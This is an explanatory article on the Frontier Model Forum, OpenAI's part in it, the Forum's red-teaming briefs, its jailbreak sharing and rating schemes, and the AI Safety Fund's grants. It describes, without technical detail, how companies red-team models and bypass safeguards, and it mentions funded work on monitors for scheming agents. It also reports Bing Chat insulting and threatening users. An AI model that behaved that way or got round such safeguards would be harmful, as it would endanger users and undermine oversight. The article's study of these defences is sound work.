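# The Frontier Model Forum's red teaming work and OpenAI's role in it

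## What is the Frontier Model Forum, and what is OpenAI's part in it?

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry association in which several of the largest American AI developers work together on safety and security. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, founded it with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on assessing and securing the most capable AI models, manages a research fund, and runs a private channel through which its members warn one another about threats. Its earliest technical guidance, from October 2023, covered red teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its dangers before somebody else does. Critics object that the Forum's guidance covers the products of the companies that fund it, and that those companies run much of the testing themselves.

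### Frontier models, red teaming and independent testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models that qualify change over the years, since one that led the field in 2023 is unremarkable in 2026. Legislators need a fixed criterion, so they use the amount of computation that goes into training a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) gives the thresholds as 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in EU law and 10^26 in the laws of California and New York.

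The Forum instead defines frontier models by performance. Its founders first defined them as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, that excluded every model already on the market. The current definition, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, is easier to apply. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, whether on ordinary benchmarks or on tests for high-risk capabilities. A company can therefore trail the leader by some months and still qualify. The Forum chose this wide definition so that more developers could contribute.

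Red teaming came to AI from cybersecurity, which had borrowed the term from military exercises. In cybersecurity, a company asks specialists to break into its network as a criminal or foreign spy would, then fixes the weaknesses they find. Testers attack an AI model largely through conversation, for example by trying to get it to explain how to culture a dangerous virus or to write working malware. They may also attack the software and servers around it. In a joint announcement, OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), the four founding companies agreed to define red teaming as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure.

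That definition doesn't specify who does the probing. In external red teaming, the company recruits outsiders, such as virologists or security researchers, and gives them access to the model. They may know far more about their subject than the company's own staff, and they have less reason to care about a launch date. But the company still chooses them and usually decides what they look at, how long they have and how much of what they find becomes public. In independent testing, someone other than the company decides what to test, how to test it and what to publish.

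Many real cases fall between the two, partly because outsiders often need the developer's cooperation to get more access than an ordinary customer has. For example, in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum's executive director told the US Congress about a trial of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a "cyber range", a simulated network for practising attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had built the range and published its own evaluation. Whatever the terms of the institute's access, that is much closer to independent testing than a company hiring experts for a fortnight.

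### How the Forum began

The Forum's founders announced it on 26 July 2023. A week earlier, as McKay noted in *Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, and OpenAI Establish Frontier Model Forum*, leading AI companies had met at the White House and agreed to voluntary commitments. The seven companies were the Forum's four founders plus Meta, Amazon and the start-up Inflection. One pledge directly relevant to red teaming was to make it easier for third parties to discover and report vulnerabilities in the companies' AI systems. Three months later, the Forum's founders presented their new research fund, the AI Safety Fund, as an important part of keeping that promise.

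The White House has since returned to the same method. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two companies outside the Forum, Nvidia and xAI, signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan that centres on independent audits and internal controls and keeps the United States on a self-regulatory course.

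The founders gave the Forum four objectives in the announcement, which Anthropic (2023) published with its partners. They wanted to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with governments, academics and civil society, and support applications of AI to problems such as climate change and early cancer detection. As part of the research objective, they promised to "enable independent, standardized evaluations of capabilities and safety". They also planned a public library of technical evaluations and benchmarks.

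The list has since changed. The Forum now has three mandates: to identify best practices and support the development of standards, to advance the science of AI safety and security, and to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. Climate and cancer are no longer included. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* uses the wording about independent evaluation to describe the purpose of the AI Safety Fund, and no longer includes it in the Forum's own mandates. This change may not mean much, since advancing the science could well include independent evaluation, but the Forum's most explicit commitment to such evaluation is now part of its grant-making.

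Chris Meserole became the Forum's first executive director on 25 October 2023. He came from outside the member companies, having directed the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The founders announced the fund and their definition of red teaming on the same day as his appointment. Amazon and Meta joined the Forum on 20 May 2024.

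### Membership, board and money

The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists three criteria for joining. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have a track record of safety, and commit to taking part in the Forum's work and supporting it financially for at least three years.

The safety criterion is the most substantive. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and to society, and must publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks. It must also provide evidence that it has a review process that could delay or suspend a model's deployment, and that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations. A developer that denied the risks or published nothing about them would fail. But the criterion requires a review process without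 setting a level of safety that a model must reach, and the applicant itself supplies the evidence.

No company appears to have joined or left in 2026. Meserole named the same six members to Congress on 4 June: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The dated list in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*, which runs to the end of July 2026, includes the arrival of Amazon and Meta and no membership change after that. Late in 2026 the Forum released a scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The Forum's announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, includes endorsements from executives at five of the six members but none from Meta. This is weak evidence that Meta has left, because companies skip press releases for many reasons. If the three-year minimum applied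 to Meta when it joined, its commitment runs until May 2027.

Most of the work happens in what the Forum calls workstreams. The annual report lists four: AI-Bio, on biological threats; AI-Cyber, on hacking; AI Security, on protecting models from attackers; and Frontier AI Frameworks, on companies' written policies on which capabilities trigger which safety measures. By 2026 the website menu, as in the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates*, also listed a fifth, AI-Nuclear. Red teaming has no workstream of its own but comes up in several. The AI-Bio group brought together specialists from inside and outside the member companies about every two months to discuss threats, tests and safeguards. Their discussions fed into three issue briefs, short publications in which the Forum records definitions and practices that its members broadly share.

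An operating board of representatives from the member companies oversees the executive director. In 2023, the four founders twice promised to add an advisory board, with a range of backgrounds and perspectives, to help guide strategy. The Forum does not mention one in its current description of its governance. Outside experts join its working groups, but every board member listed in the annual report is an employee of a member company.

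The Forum is a small organisation funded by members' fees. Its operating revenue was $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. Its first tax return, available on Siviq, a website that republishes the filings of American non-profits, covers July 2023 to June 2024. Dues made up all but $1,096 of that year's income. The Forum spent about $1.03 million, including some $202,000 on legal fees, and Meserole did not hire his first employee until March 2024. A budget of that size pays for meetings, papers and a few specialists, but would not pay for a laboratory that could test members' models at any depth.

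The Forum also does not appear to have the authority to do so. Its published account of its mandates, governance and funding includes no power to license a model, inspect a member's work or penalise a company that ignores the guidance. Meserole described even the members' agreement to share information about threats as voluntary. A company that falls short of a Forum brief may be embarrassed among its peers, but the Forum has announced no procedure for dealing with it. Three members may want something firmer. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, those companies are planning a separate standards body, also without government oversight.

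### OpenAI's seat

OpenAI is one of the Forum's four founders and one of its six members, and formally it has no privileges that the others lack. It contributed to the AI Safety Fund, as did the other three founders and philanthropic donors. It appoints one director, as every voting member does under the rules in the tax return.

In the Forum's first year that director was Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. Speaking for the company in the founding announcement, she urged AI developers, above all the makers of the strongest systems, to "align on common ground" and adopt safety practices that can change with the technology. By the time of the annual report, Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, held the seat. Baker had the same job title when she endorsed the jailbreak scheme in late 2026. The Forum did not mention her board role then, but she is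 the most recent OpenAI director on record.

According to the tax return, the company directors spent an average of one hour a week on Forum work and were not paid by the Forum. Four of the six board members in the annual report have "policy" or "global affairs" in their titles, and none has a title that refers to testing or research. Any technical influence OpenAI has on the Forum's guidance probably comes more from the staff it sends to the working groups than from its board seat.

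Outsiders cannot measure how much influence OpenAI has on the Forum. The Forum does not break down its dues by company and has not published its membership fee. Its two revenue totals would fit a flat fee of $500,000 a member, with four members paying at first and six later, but this is only an inference. The founders put the initial size of the AI Safety Fund at over $10 million without giving each donor's share. The Forum publishes its guidance under its own name. When the jailbreak scheme appeared, Anthropic's head of public affairs thanked "the security experts across member companies who put this together", which confirms that members' staff write such texts jointly but does not show who wrote what. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute a particular passage in a Forum paper to OpenAI.

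### A safety body or a lobby

The Forum calls itself "an industry-supported non-profit dedicated to advancing frontier AI safety and security". On the day it launched, Confino (2023) wrote in *Fortune* magazine, in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, that the companies had formed a trade organisation to help craft regulation. The headline suggested that it "may be the first true A.I. lobby".

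The two descriptions overlap. The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business leagues such as trade associations and chambers of commerce. The law allows such bodies to lobby, but the Forum has a policy against it, and Meserole told Congress that he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. He then advised lawmakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including the Forum's, instead of creating new ones, and to ask for clearer guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export-control law. The Forum has also filed five public comments with US government bodies since September 2024, on subjects including the misuse of AI models and draft standards for testing.

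Whether this amounts to lobbying depends on the definition. Under American disclosure law, testimony to a congressional committee and written answers to a published request for comment are not lobbying contacts. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who has written a book on lobbying, defines it much more broadly. He told Confino that any attempt by an organisation to influence policymaking can count. By that definition the Forum lobbies, openly and on a modest scale, as do many universities and charities.

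*Fortune* was also guessing at the future of a body founded only hours earlier. Most of what the Forum has published since then covers how companies should assess and protect their models, and comparatively little is aimed at legislators. Fagan's more lasting point was that lawmakers will rely on the industry's expertise, whether or not anyone calls it lobbying, because the companies know how they built their systems and regulators do not. He thought it was up to policymakers to prevent undue influence.

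## What do the Forum's publications say about red teaming?

The Frontier Model Forum published *What is Red Teaming?*, a short issue brief, on 24 October 2023. It defines red teaming, briefly describes how companies use the results, and includes four case studies, one from each founding company. The Forum wrote it because people often cited red teaming as a way to make AI safer without a clear idea of what the term covered.

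### The 2023 definition

Under the founders' definition, red teamers look for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. A harmful capability is something the model can do, such as helping a novice plan a cyberattack, whether or not anyone has asked it to. A harmful output is a specific reply, such as an insult or a leaked phone number. The brief doesn't explain what a threat to infrastructure is, but it says testers should examine data, infrastructure and applications as well as replies, so the phrase presumably means weaknesses in what surrounds the model. The definition also applies to "systems and products", which matters because a chatbot with filters and a search engine attached can behave quite differently from the model alone.

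The Forum's definition of AI red teaming requires only structured probing, whereas red teams in cybersecurity imitate a likely adversary. A tester who finds a biased answer while playing an ordinary customer is therefore red teaming in the Forum's sense, though a network security specialist might not call it that.

The Forum presents red teaming as part of a cycle in which testers probe the system and find a failure, the company measures how widespread the failure is, engineers add a safeguard, and the company reruns its evaluations to see whether the safeguard works. Suppose a tester once gets dangerous chemical advice out of a model. The company can't tell from one reply whether the same thing would happen in one conversation in ten or one in a million, so staff write several thousand similar questions, record how often the model gives harmful answers, and repeat the test after changing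 the model.

### OpenAI's test of GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, seven months before it released GPT-4. It recruited 41 researchers and industry professionals from fields including chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, fairness, law, education, healthcare and alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). OpenAI chose the fields based partly on problems already seen in language models and partly on its users' growing interest in certain subjects. It chose the individuals for their research or experience in those fields.

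The experts used early versions of GPT-4 and later versions with safeguards still under development. OpenAI started with a guess about where the worst risks lay, had the experts test those areas, and adjusted the plan as results came in. It ran further rounds as it added safeguards. The findings led to more safety research and testing. OpenAI says it used technical changes, usage policies, and enforcement of those policies to reduce the risk in many of the areas the experts had identified.

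OpenAI also said that some risks remained and that the work was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". It published a summary of the results in the GPT-4 System Card, the safety document released with the model. The case study doesn't include how many hours the experts worked, how many failures they found or how many of those OpenAI fixed, so readers can't judge from it how thorough the test was.

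OpenAI's staff later published a much fuller account of the company's method, *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024). It divides a campaign into four steps. OpenAI chooses testers according to its goals and its open questions about the model, then picks the version they will use. It gives them an interface, instructions and a report format, then turns their findings into repeatable evaluations. A typical report contains the prompt, the reply, the type of harm, and a severity rating with the tester's reasons for it.

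Companies face a trade-off in choosing which version of a model to test. Testing an early model without safeguards can give the company a first idea of what the model can do, but such models are awkward to use and the findings may be out of date by launch. Testing the finished product, with all its filters and monitoring, covers exactly what customers get, but by then they already have it. Testing versions in between has turned up problems that OpenAI had time to fix. Outside testers found a way past the filters against sexual images in DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and the company strengthened the filters before deployment. Others discovered that GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, sometimes imitated the voice of the person talking to it.

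Ahmad and colleagues give four purposes for external red teaming, including independent assessment, which they think builds trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". They also write that OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first decisions about what to test, because they have seen the early results and know how the model was built. The outside testers can then refine or add to the list. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but OpenAI still selects the testers, the model version and the reporting format, so its external red teaming falls short of independent testing.

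For a general definition, the OpenAI paper quotes President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed six days after the Forum's brief appeared. The order describes red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities", often done in collaboration with the developer and usually by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. The Forum's definition leaves out this adversarial element. Both definitions would cover tests by the company's own staff as well as by outsiders.

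### Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Microsoft, like OpenAI, tested GPT-4. It learned of the model in October 2022 and gathered more than 20 specialists from across the company, in fields including law, engineering and security. They probed the raw model before Microsoft had added any safeguards, and tried to find as many kinds of failure as they could. Microsoft also gave a small group of national security experts access to the model and interviewed them about what they saw.

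A second round covered Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4. More than 50 staff experts tested it with safeguards in place, in weekly sprints that each focused on a few features or risks. They passed their results to the teams that measured and fixed problems. They started with a list of risks from the first round but still found new ones, and Microsoft concluded that a company has to test both the model and the products built on it. The case study doesn't cover what happened in February 2023, when Bing Chat became notorious soon after its launch for insulting and threatening some of its users. The brief would have been more useful if it had explained how more than 50 testers missed this behavior or, if they did find it, why Microsoft launched anyway.

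Google DeepMind's case study involved very little human probing. Its researchers had one language model write questions for another, a conversational version of the company's Gopher model. An automated scoring model then picked out the questions that had led to harmful replies. The researchers also trained the question-writing model on those questions, which made its later questions harder while keeping them varied. They looked for offensive language, leaks of private data, inappropriate contact details and bias against groups.

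The machine-written questions drew offensive replies at least as effectively as questions people had written for earlier studies. According to the brief, the methods together produced about 500,000 questions that elicited offensive responses, but the abstract of the original research paper mentions only tens of thousands of offensive replies. The 500,000 may instead be the number of questions the model generated.

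Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts over six months in 2023 to test whether its models could help someone cause harm with biology. The experts first helped define which threats mattered, which obstacles hold an attacker back, and which tasks would show whether a model could remove those obstacles. They then questioned the model at length. Anthropic taught them how to bypass its safeguards and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring that applies to the public.

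The researchers found that the models sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied but frequent in some. Larger models appeared more capable, and Anthropic worried that, without safeguards, such risks could become real within two to three years, or by 2026 at the latest.

The four exercises were all called red teaming but had little else in common. OpenAI used outside experts as testers, Microsoft used mostly employees, Google DeepMind used software, and Anthropic used specialists in a single field. The companies also disagreed about what counts as a result. Google DeepMind could count every offensive reply as a success for the testers. Anthropic held that one alarming reply proves little, because a model must give reliable help across many tasks before it adds much to a national security risk. OpenAI and Microsoft mainly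 produced lists of problems to investigate. The case studies don't show which company tested its model best. The brief doesn't even compare the findings on GPT-4, which two of the companies tested within months of each other.

### Is the definition too vague?

The brief contains no best practices or commitments, which disappointed some people in the AI safety community who had hoped for both. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made a more detailed criticism in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They examined six exercises, including the four in the brief, and surveyed the research literature. They found no agreement on what red teaming is for, who should do it or what should happen afterwards. The organisers had published specific examples of the harmful behaviour they found in only three of the six cases.

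Feffer and colleagues called the executive order's definition of red teaming "strikingly vague" and quoted the Forum's admission that the term lacked clarity. Both the order and the Forum's definition leave open which risks a red team can be expected to catch, who should take part and with what resources, and who should learn the results. The researchers accepted that companies may use red teaming well in private, but they objected to offering it as the answer to every risk, which they thought came close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

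As a remedy, they proposed a list of questions for anyone who plans or reports a red teaming exercise. OpenAI's case study includes answers to some of them, such as how OpenAI chose the experts and roughly which versions they used, but not to others, including how much time the experts had, what level of risk OpenAI would have accepted and who was responsible for the fixes.

This would be a harsh verdict on the brief alone. The Forum's stated aim was to help readers understand the range of techniques that companies were then calling red teaming, and it did that fairly candidly. Anthropic's contribution even describes red teaming as "more art than science". A strict standard in October 2023 might also have locked in methods that nobody had yet compared.

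The complaint applies more strongly to the Forum's later publications. In their joint announcement, the founders presented the brief as a starting point for sharing best practices on red teaming. By September 2026 the Frontier Model Forum listed 18 issue briefs, and only the 2023 brief had a title about red teaming. In August 2025 the Forum published a separate technical report on third-party assessments, which covers testing by outsiders. The rest of its advice on red teaming is scattered through documents about evaluation more generally.

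### Red teaming among other tests

The first of these was *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, which the Forum based on interviews and workshops with its members' safety experts. Unlike the 2023 brief, it makes recommendations, though it never uses the term red teaming. It advises companies to test whole systems as well as models, which was also Microsoft's conclusion about Bing Chat. It also advises them to test both how a system behaves for ordinary users and how it stands up to attackers, because each kind of test misses problems the other would catch, and to vary the wording of their prompts, since a small change can produce a very different answer.

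The Forum suggested that companies publish some of their test prompts and keep the rest hidden. Outsiders can't check a test they know nothing about. But if a company publishes all its prompts, they may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being any safer. Some prompts would also be dangerous to publish.

In December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* discussed red teaming alongside two other methods, benchmarks and controlled trials. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, scored the same way each time so that companies can compare models. A controlled trial measures a model's effect on people. For example, researchers might give one group an AI model and another only a web search, then ask both to complete steps of a laboratory procedure. The difference between the groups indicates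 how much the model adds to what a person could already do.

In this scheme, red teaming is the most adversarial method and the best suited to finding risks nobody has thought of. Benchmarks are better for measuring how common a problem is, and trials give better evidence of whether the model would actually help somebody cause harm.

The taxonomy also separates tests of a model's full abilities, before safeguards, from tests of the safeguards. That distinction would have made the 2023 case studies easier to follow. Anthropic's biosecurity work mostly tested abilities, Microsoft's second round tested a product with its safeguards on, and OpenAI's exercise mixed the two kinds of test. By this time the Forum had also stopped using its own definition of red teaming. The taxonomy quotes the executive order's instead, as OpenAI's paper had a month earlier.

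### Sharing jailbreaks between companies

A jailbreak that one company's testers find may well work on a rival's model. Anthropic wrote in the 2023 brief that it was setting up a process for reporting national security risks to other developers, and the founders jointly announced a similar plan. Seventeen months later, in March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all its members had signed a formal agreement.

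The agreement is voluntary and covers information about vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks; threats, such as groups trying to break into or manipulate a model; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum had already tried this kind of sharing with material its members were publishing. It arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about several jailbreaks Anthropic had found and about OpenAI's threat intelligence reports.

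Members have since used the agreement, though outsiders can't tell how much. In February 2026, the Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities and whole collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum.

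Three months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* named OpenAI and the other five members as the participants. It listed informing red teaming exercises among the permitted uses of shared information, so a weakness found at one company can become a test at another. The Forum credited the first year with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gave no examples or figures. The good reasons for withholding a working jailbreak don't apply to the number of jailbreaks shared or the time members took to fix them.

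People outside the member companies have a harder time reporting jailbreaks. In August 2026, Adam Gleave and co-authors wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting them. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. Developers listened to FAR.AI, which had contacts with them, but they disputed how serious a finding was, set their own timetable for fixes and didn't guarantee to act.

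### Grading jailbreaks

The Forum's jailbreak rating scheme, which an OpenAI executive endorsed, may help with disputes of that kind. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reported in November that the scheme rates a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. The scheme is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score flaws in ordinary software and decide which to fix first.

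The Forum's scheme may have grown out of a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026, after putting its Claude Fable 5 model back on the market. According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic was writing the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft's scale runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Three of its four criteria resemble the Forum's, and the fourth is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the jailbreak.

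Anthropic's draft shows how such a scale can work, though the final rules may differ. Reviewers first score the capability gain from 0 to 4. If it is 0, the jailbreak is rated 0 overall, even if it is public and anyone can use it. Otherwise, they add the scores for the other three criteria to the capability score. For example, a jailbreak that scores 3 for capability gain and 1 for each of the others has a total of 6. Reviewers convert the total into a provisional level, which they may raise, for instance if no fix is available soon, but may not lower.

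Capability gain depends on what attackers could already do without the jailbreak. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would score 0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This approach keeps attention on new dangers, but a jailbreak's rating can fall because rival models have caught up, even if the help it gives an attacker is just as harmful as before.

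A shared scale would let a researcher and a company argue about a jailbreak in the same terms, but it would not by itself take the decision away from the company. Anthropic, for example, invites outsiders to submit jailbreaks for Fable 5 and reviews the submissions itself.

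## What has the AI Safety Fund paid for?

The AI Safety Fund pays researchers outside the big AI companies to study the most capable models. It has given about $9.2 million to 23 recipients in two rounds of grants. The best-known result of this funding is a test of practical virology on which AI models outscored trained virologists.

### Donors and sums

When the Forum's founders announced the fund in October 2023, they argued that AI was advancing quickly and university safety research needed to catch up. They had also promised the White House to help outsiders find and report flaws in their systems, which requires funding. According to the announcement on OpenAI's website, the fund's "primary focus" would be new evaluations and red teaming techniques, especially for dangerous capabilities. The money would go to independent researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups around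 the world.

The donors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Packard Foundation had not formally committed its money at the time. OpenAI's share and the split between companies and philanthropists do not appear to be public, so either group could have given most of the money.

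The Frontier Model Forum puts the fund at "$10 million+" on its *AI Safety Fund* page and at $12 million in its annual report. Later donations may explain the difference, since the founders said in 2023 that they expected more.

In the first round, in April 2024, the fund approached researchers itself and gave 12 recipients a total of $4 million for work on biosafety evaluations, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behavior by AI. For the second round, it published open calls in November and December 2024 on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from 11 December 2025, lists 11 recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who received more than $5.2 million in total.

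Applicants submitted those proposals by the end of January 2025, and the Forum awarded the grants about ten months later, in November. That is a long time in a field where a leading model can be out of date within a year, and the calls allowed projects to run for up to another year after the award.

The Forum doesn't appear to have made any grants in 2026. In August its page on the fund still listed only two rounds, and the latest news was the December announcement. The Forum plans to spend what is left on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks in safety research. If the fund is $12 million, a little under $3 million remains before running costs. If it is just over $10 million, there may be enough for two or three more grants.

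Other funders spend far more. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expects to spend over $100 million on biosecurity in 2026, according to its biosecurity *Request for Proposals*, though this covers much more than AI. A closer comparison is the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute. It gave £27 million to 60 projects in its first round, according to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026). OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, about four-fifths of what the AI Safety Fund has granted in two rounds. That contribution is public, so it's hard to see why OpenAI's contribution to the Forum's fund should be secret.

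### The grants closest to red teaming

"Automated Red-Teaming for Biosecurity Risks", by the company Faculty AI, is the only one of the 11 projects in the second round with red teaming in its title. Automated red teaming uses software to write the attacks, as Google DeepMind did in its 2023 case study. Biosecurity experts are scarce, and a program can try thousands of wordings while an expert tries a few dozen. Judging the replies is difficult because telling a useful laboratory protocol from a plausible but wrong one takes specialist knowledge.

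FAR.AI received a grant for "Quantifying the Safety-Adversary Gap in Large Language Models", which presumably means measuring how far defenses lag behind attacks. SecureBio, which works to prevent pandemics, is testing whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. This goes further than asking a model questions, since an agent might complete steps that a person would otherwise have to do. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has a similar project on the cybersecurity risks of agents that can operate a computer.

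The Forum's announcement gives only titles, but the fund's requests for proposals show what it was looking for. The AI Safety Fund's biosecurity *RFP* (2024) asked for red teaming, benchmarks and controlled trials on whether a model could help someone hide the making of a biological weapon, for example by dealing with contract laboratories on their behalf to get around the usual checks. The fund also wanted ways to remove dangerous knowledge from models and to stop people from removing safeguards from models they can download.

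Several other grants have little to do with red teaming. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme, or covertly pursue their own goals. Morgan State University is comparing how people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and the University of Toronto is studying how groups of AI agents might regulate one another through sanctions. These are reasonable things to fund, but even counting the new evaluations, red teaming looks like one subject among many rather than the main purpose the founders described.

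### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's earlier work for the fund has been far more influential. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether an AI model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. SecureBio developed it with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC, according to the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025). The test came out in April 2025, before the second round of grants, so the fund's support must date from the first round.

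A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with a photograph, and asks what caused the problem or what to do next. The knowledge needed to answer tends to pass from colleague to colleague and seldom reaches textbooks. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how this knowledge was collected. The virologists recruited had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. Sixty-eight of them wrote more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory work.

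Other experts then anonymously reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio also had non-experts try the questions with web search and threw out any they could answer. That left 322 questions, of which 221 included an image and 101 were text only.

For comparison, SecureBio asked virologists only about methods they had named as their specialties, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them had answered. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6%. The earliest model to beat the median virologist was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, more than a year before the test was available.

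Experts did badly even in their own fields. The correct answer to each question is one that a few virologists agreed on after review, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse than expected at arriving at that consensus. Models are trained on far more papers, forums and patents than any one person could read, so they may be drawing on the combined knowledge of the field. Some of the official answers may also be wrong. SecureBio noticed a few cases in which the models consistently disagreed with the official answer, and had started to wonder how to grade models once experts are no longer a reliable guide.

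A high score doesn't mean that a model could help a novice make a weapon. The test covers standard research methods, and SecureBio left out material it considered too hazardous. A novice would also have to know enough to ask the right question, and then do the work by hand.

To study that last step, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, another non-profit concerned with pandemics, paid for a separate controlled laboratory trial. The participants were to be novices, according to the Forum's June 2025 *Latest from the FMF*.

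The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52* credits the virology test with leading xAI, the developer of Grok, to add safeguards to its systems. The center helped make the test, so it isn't a neutral judge of its influence. The test's makers recommended that public AI systems not offer the most dangerous virology skills, and that companies give researchers at suitable institutions access after checking who they are.

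Leading models have outscored expert virologists on the test since at least 2025, and that result no longer distinguishes one leading model from another. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. The top score on the text-only questions rose more than fourfold over that period, and o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists. Developers still use the test in late 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ranks its model among the highest performers on the text-only questions, where experts scored 21.1%. The full test now has 279 questions, so new scores aren't strictly comparable with those from 2025.

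### Who chooses the grantees?

The founders hired the Meridian Institute, an American non-profit, to run the fund. An advisory committee was to support its work, made up of outside experts, experts from AI companies and people with experience in grant-making. The companies therefore had some say from the start, though they may not have had a vote.

The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) on cybersecurity describes the fund as "independent of its funders" and states that critical views of those funders won't rule out a grant. Applicants also had to meet a conflict of interest policy. Evaluators would judge proposals on eight criteria, including feasibility, the team's qualifications and plans for handling dangerous findings.

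Meridian, the fund's outside administrator, announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund directly. Researchers had already applied for the second round of grants, but nobody had received one. The Forum, whose board consists of member companies' employees, then awarded the money. It credited "a rigorous review process" but did not name the reviewers. This doesn't mean that any company interfered, and a company that wanted flattering results would be unlikely to choose Apollo Research or FAR.AI. But an outside administrator was the fund's clearest protection against interference, and the Forum has not announced a replacement.

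The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says the fund also restricted its support to projects on "deployed versions" of leading models. That rules out unreleased models, early versions without safeguards, and models used only by a company's own staff. Grantees can therefore find serious flaws only in models that customers are already using. These grants could not have funded the tests that outside experts ran on GPT-4 for OpenAI months before its launch.

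Limiting projects to public models means that researchers don't need special access from developers and that others can repeat their work. It would also have been hard for Meridian to promise access to other organizations' unreleased models. In the second round, the calls on cybersecurity and on AI agents, the latter in the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024) from December, kept a requirement to focus on leading models and their deployed versions. The biosecurity call was for research that applied to the deployment of leading models, but its eligibility rules did not limit projects to deployed versions and also allowed work on specialized biological design tools.

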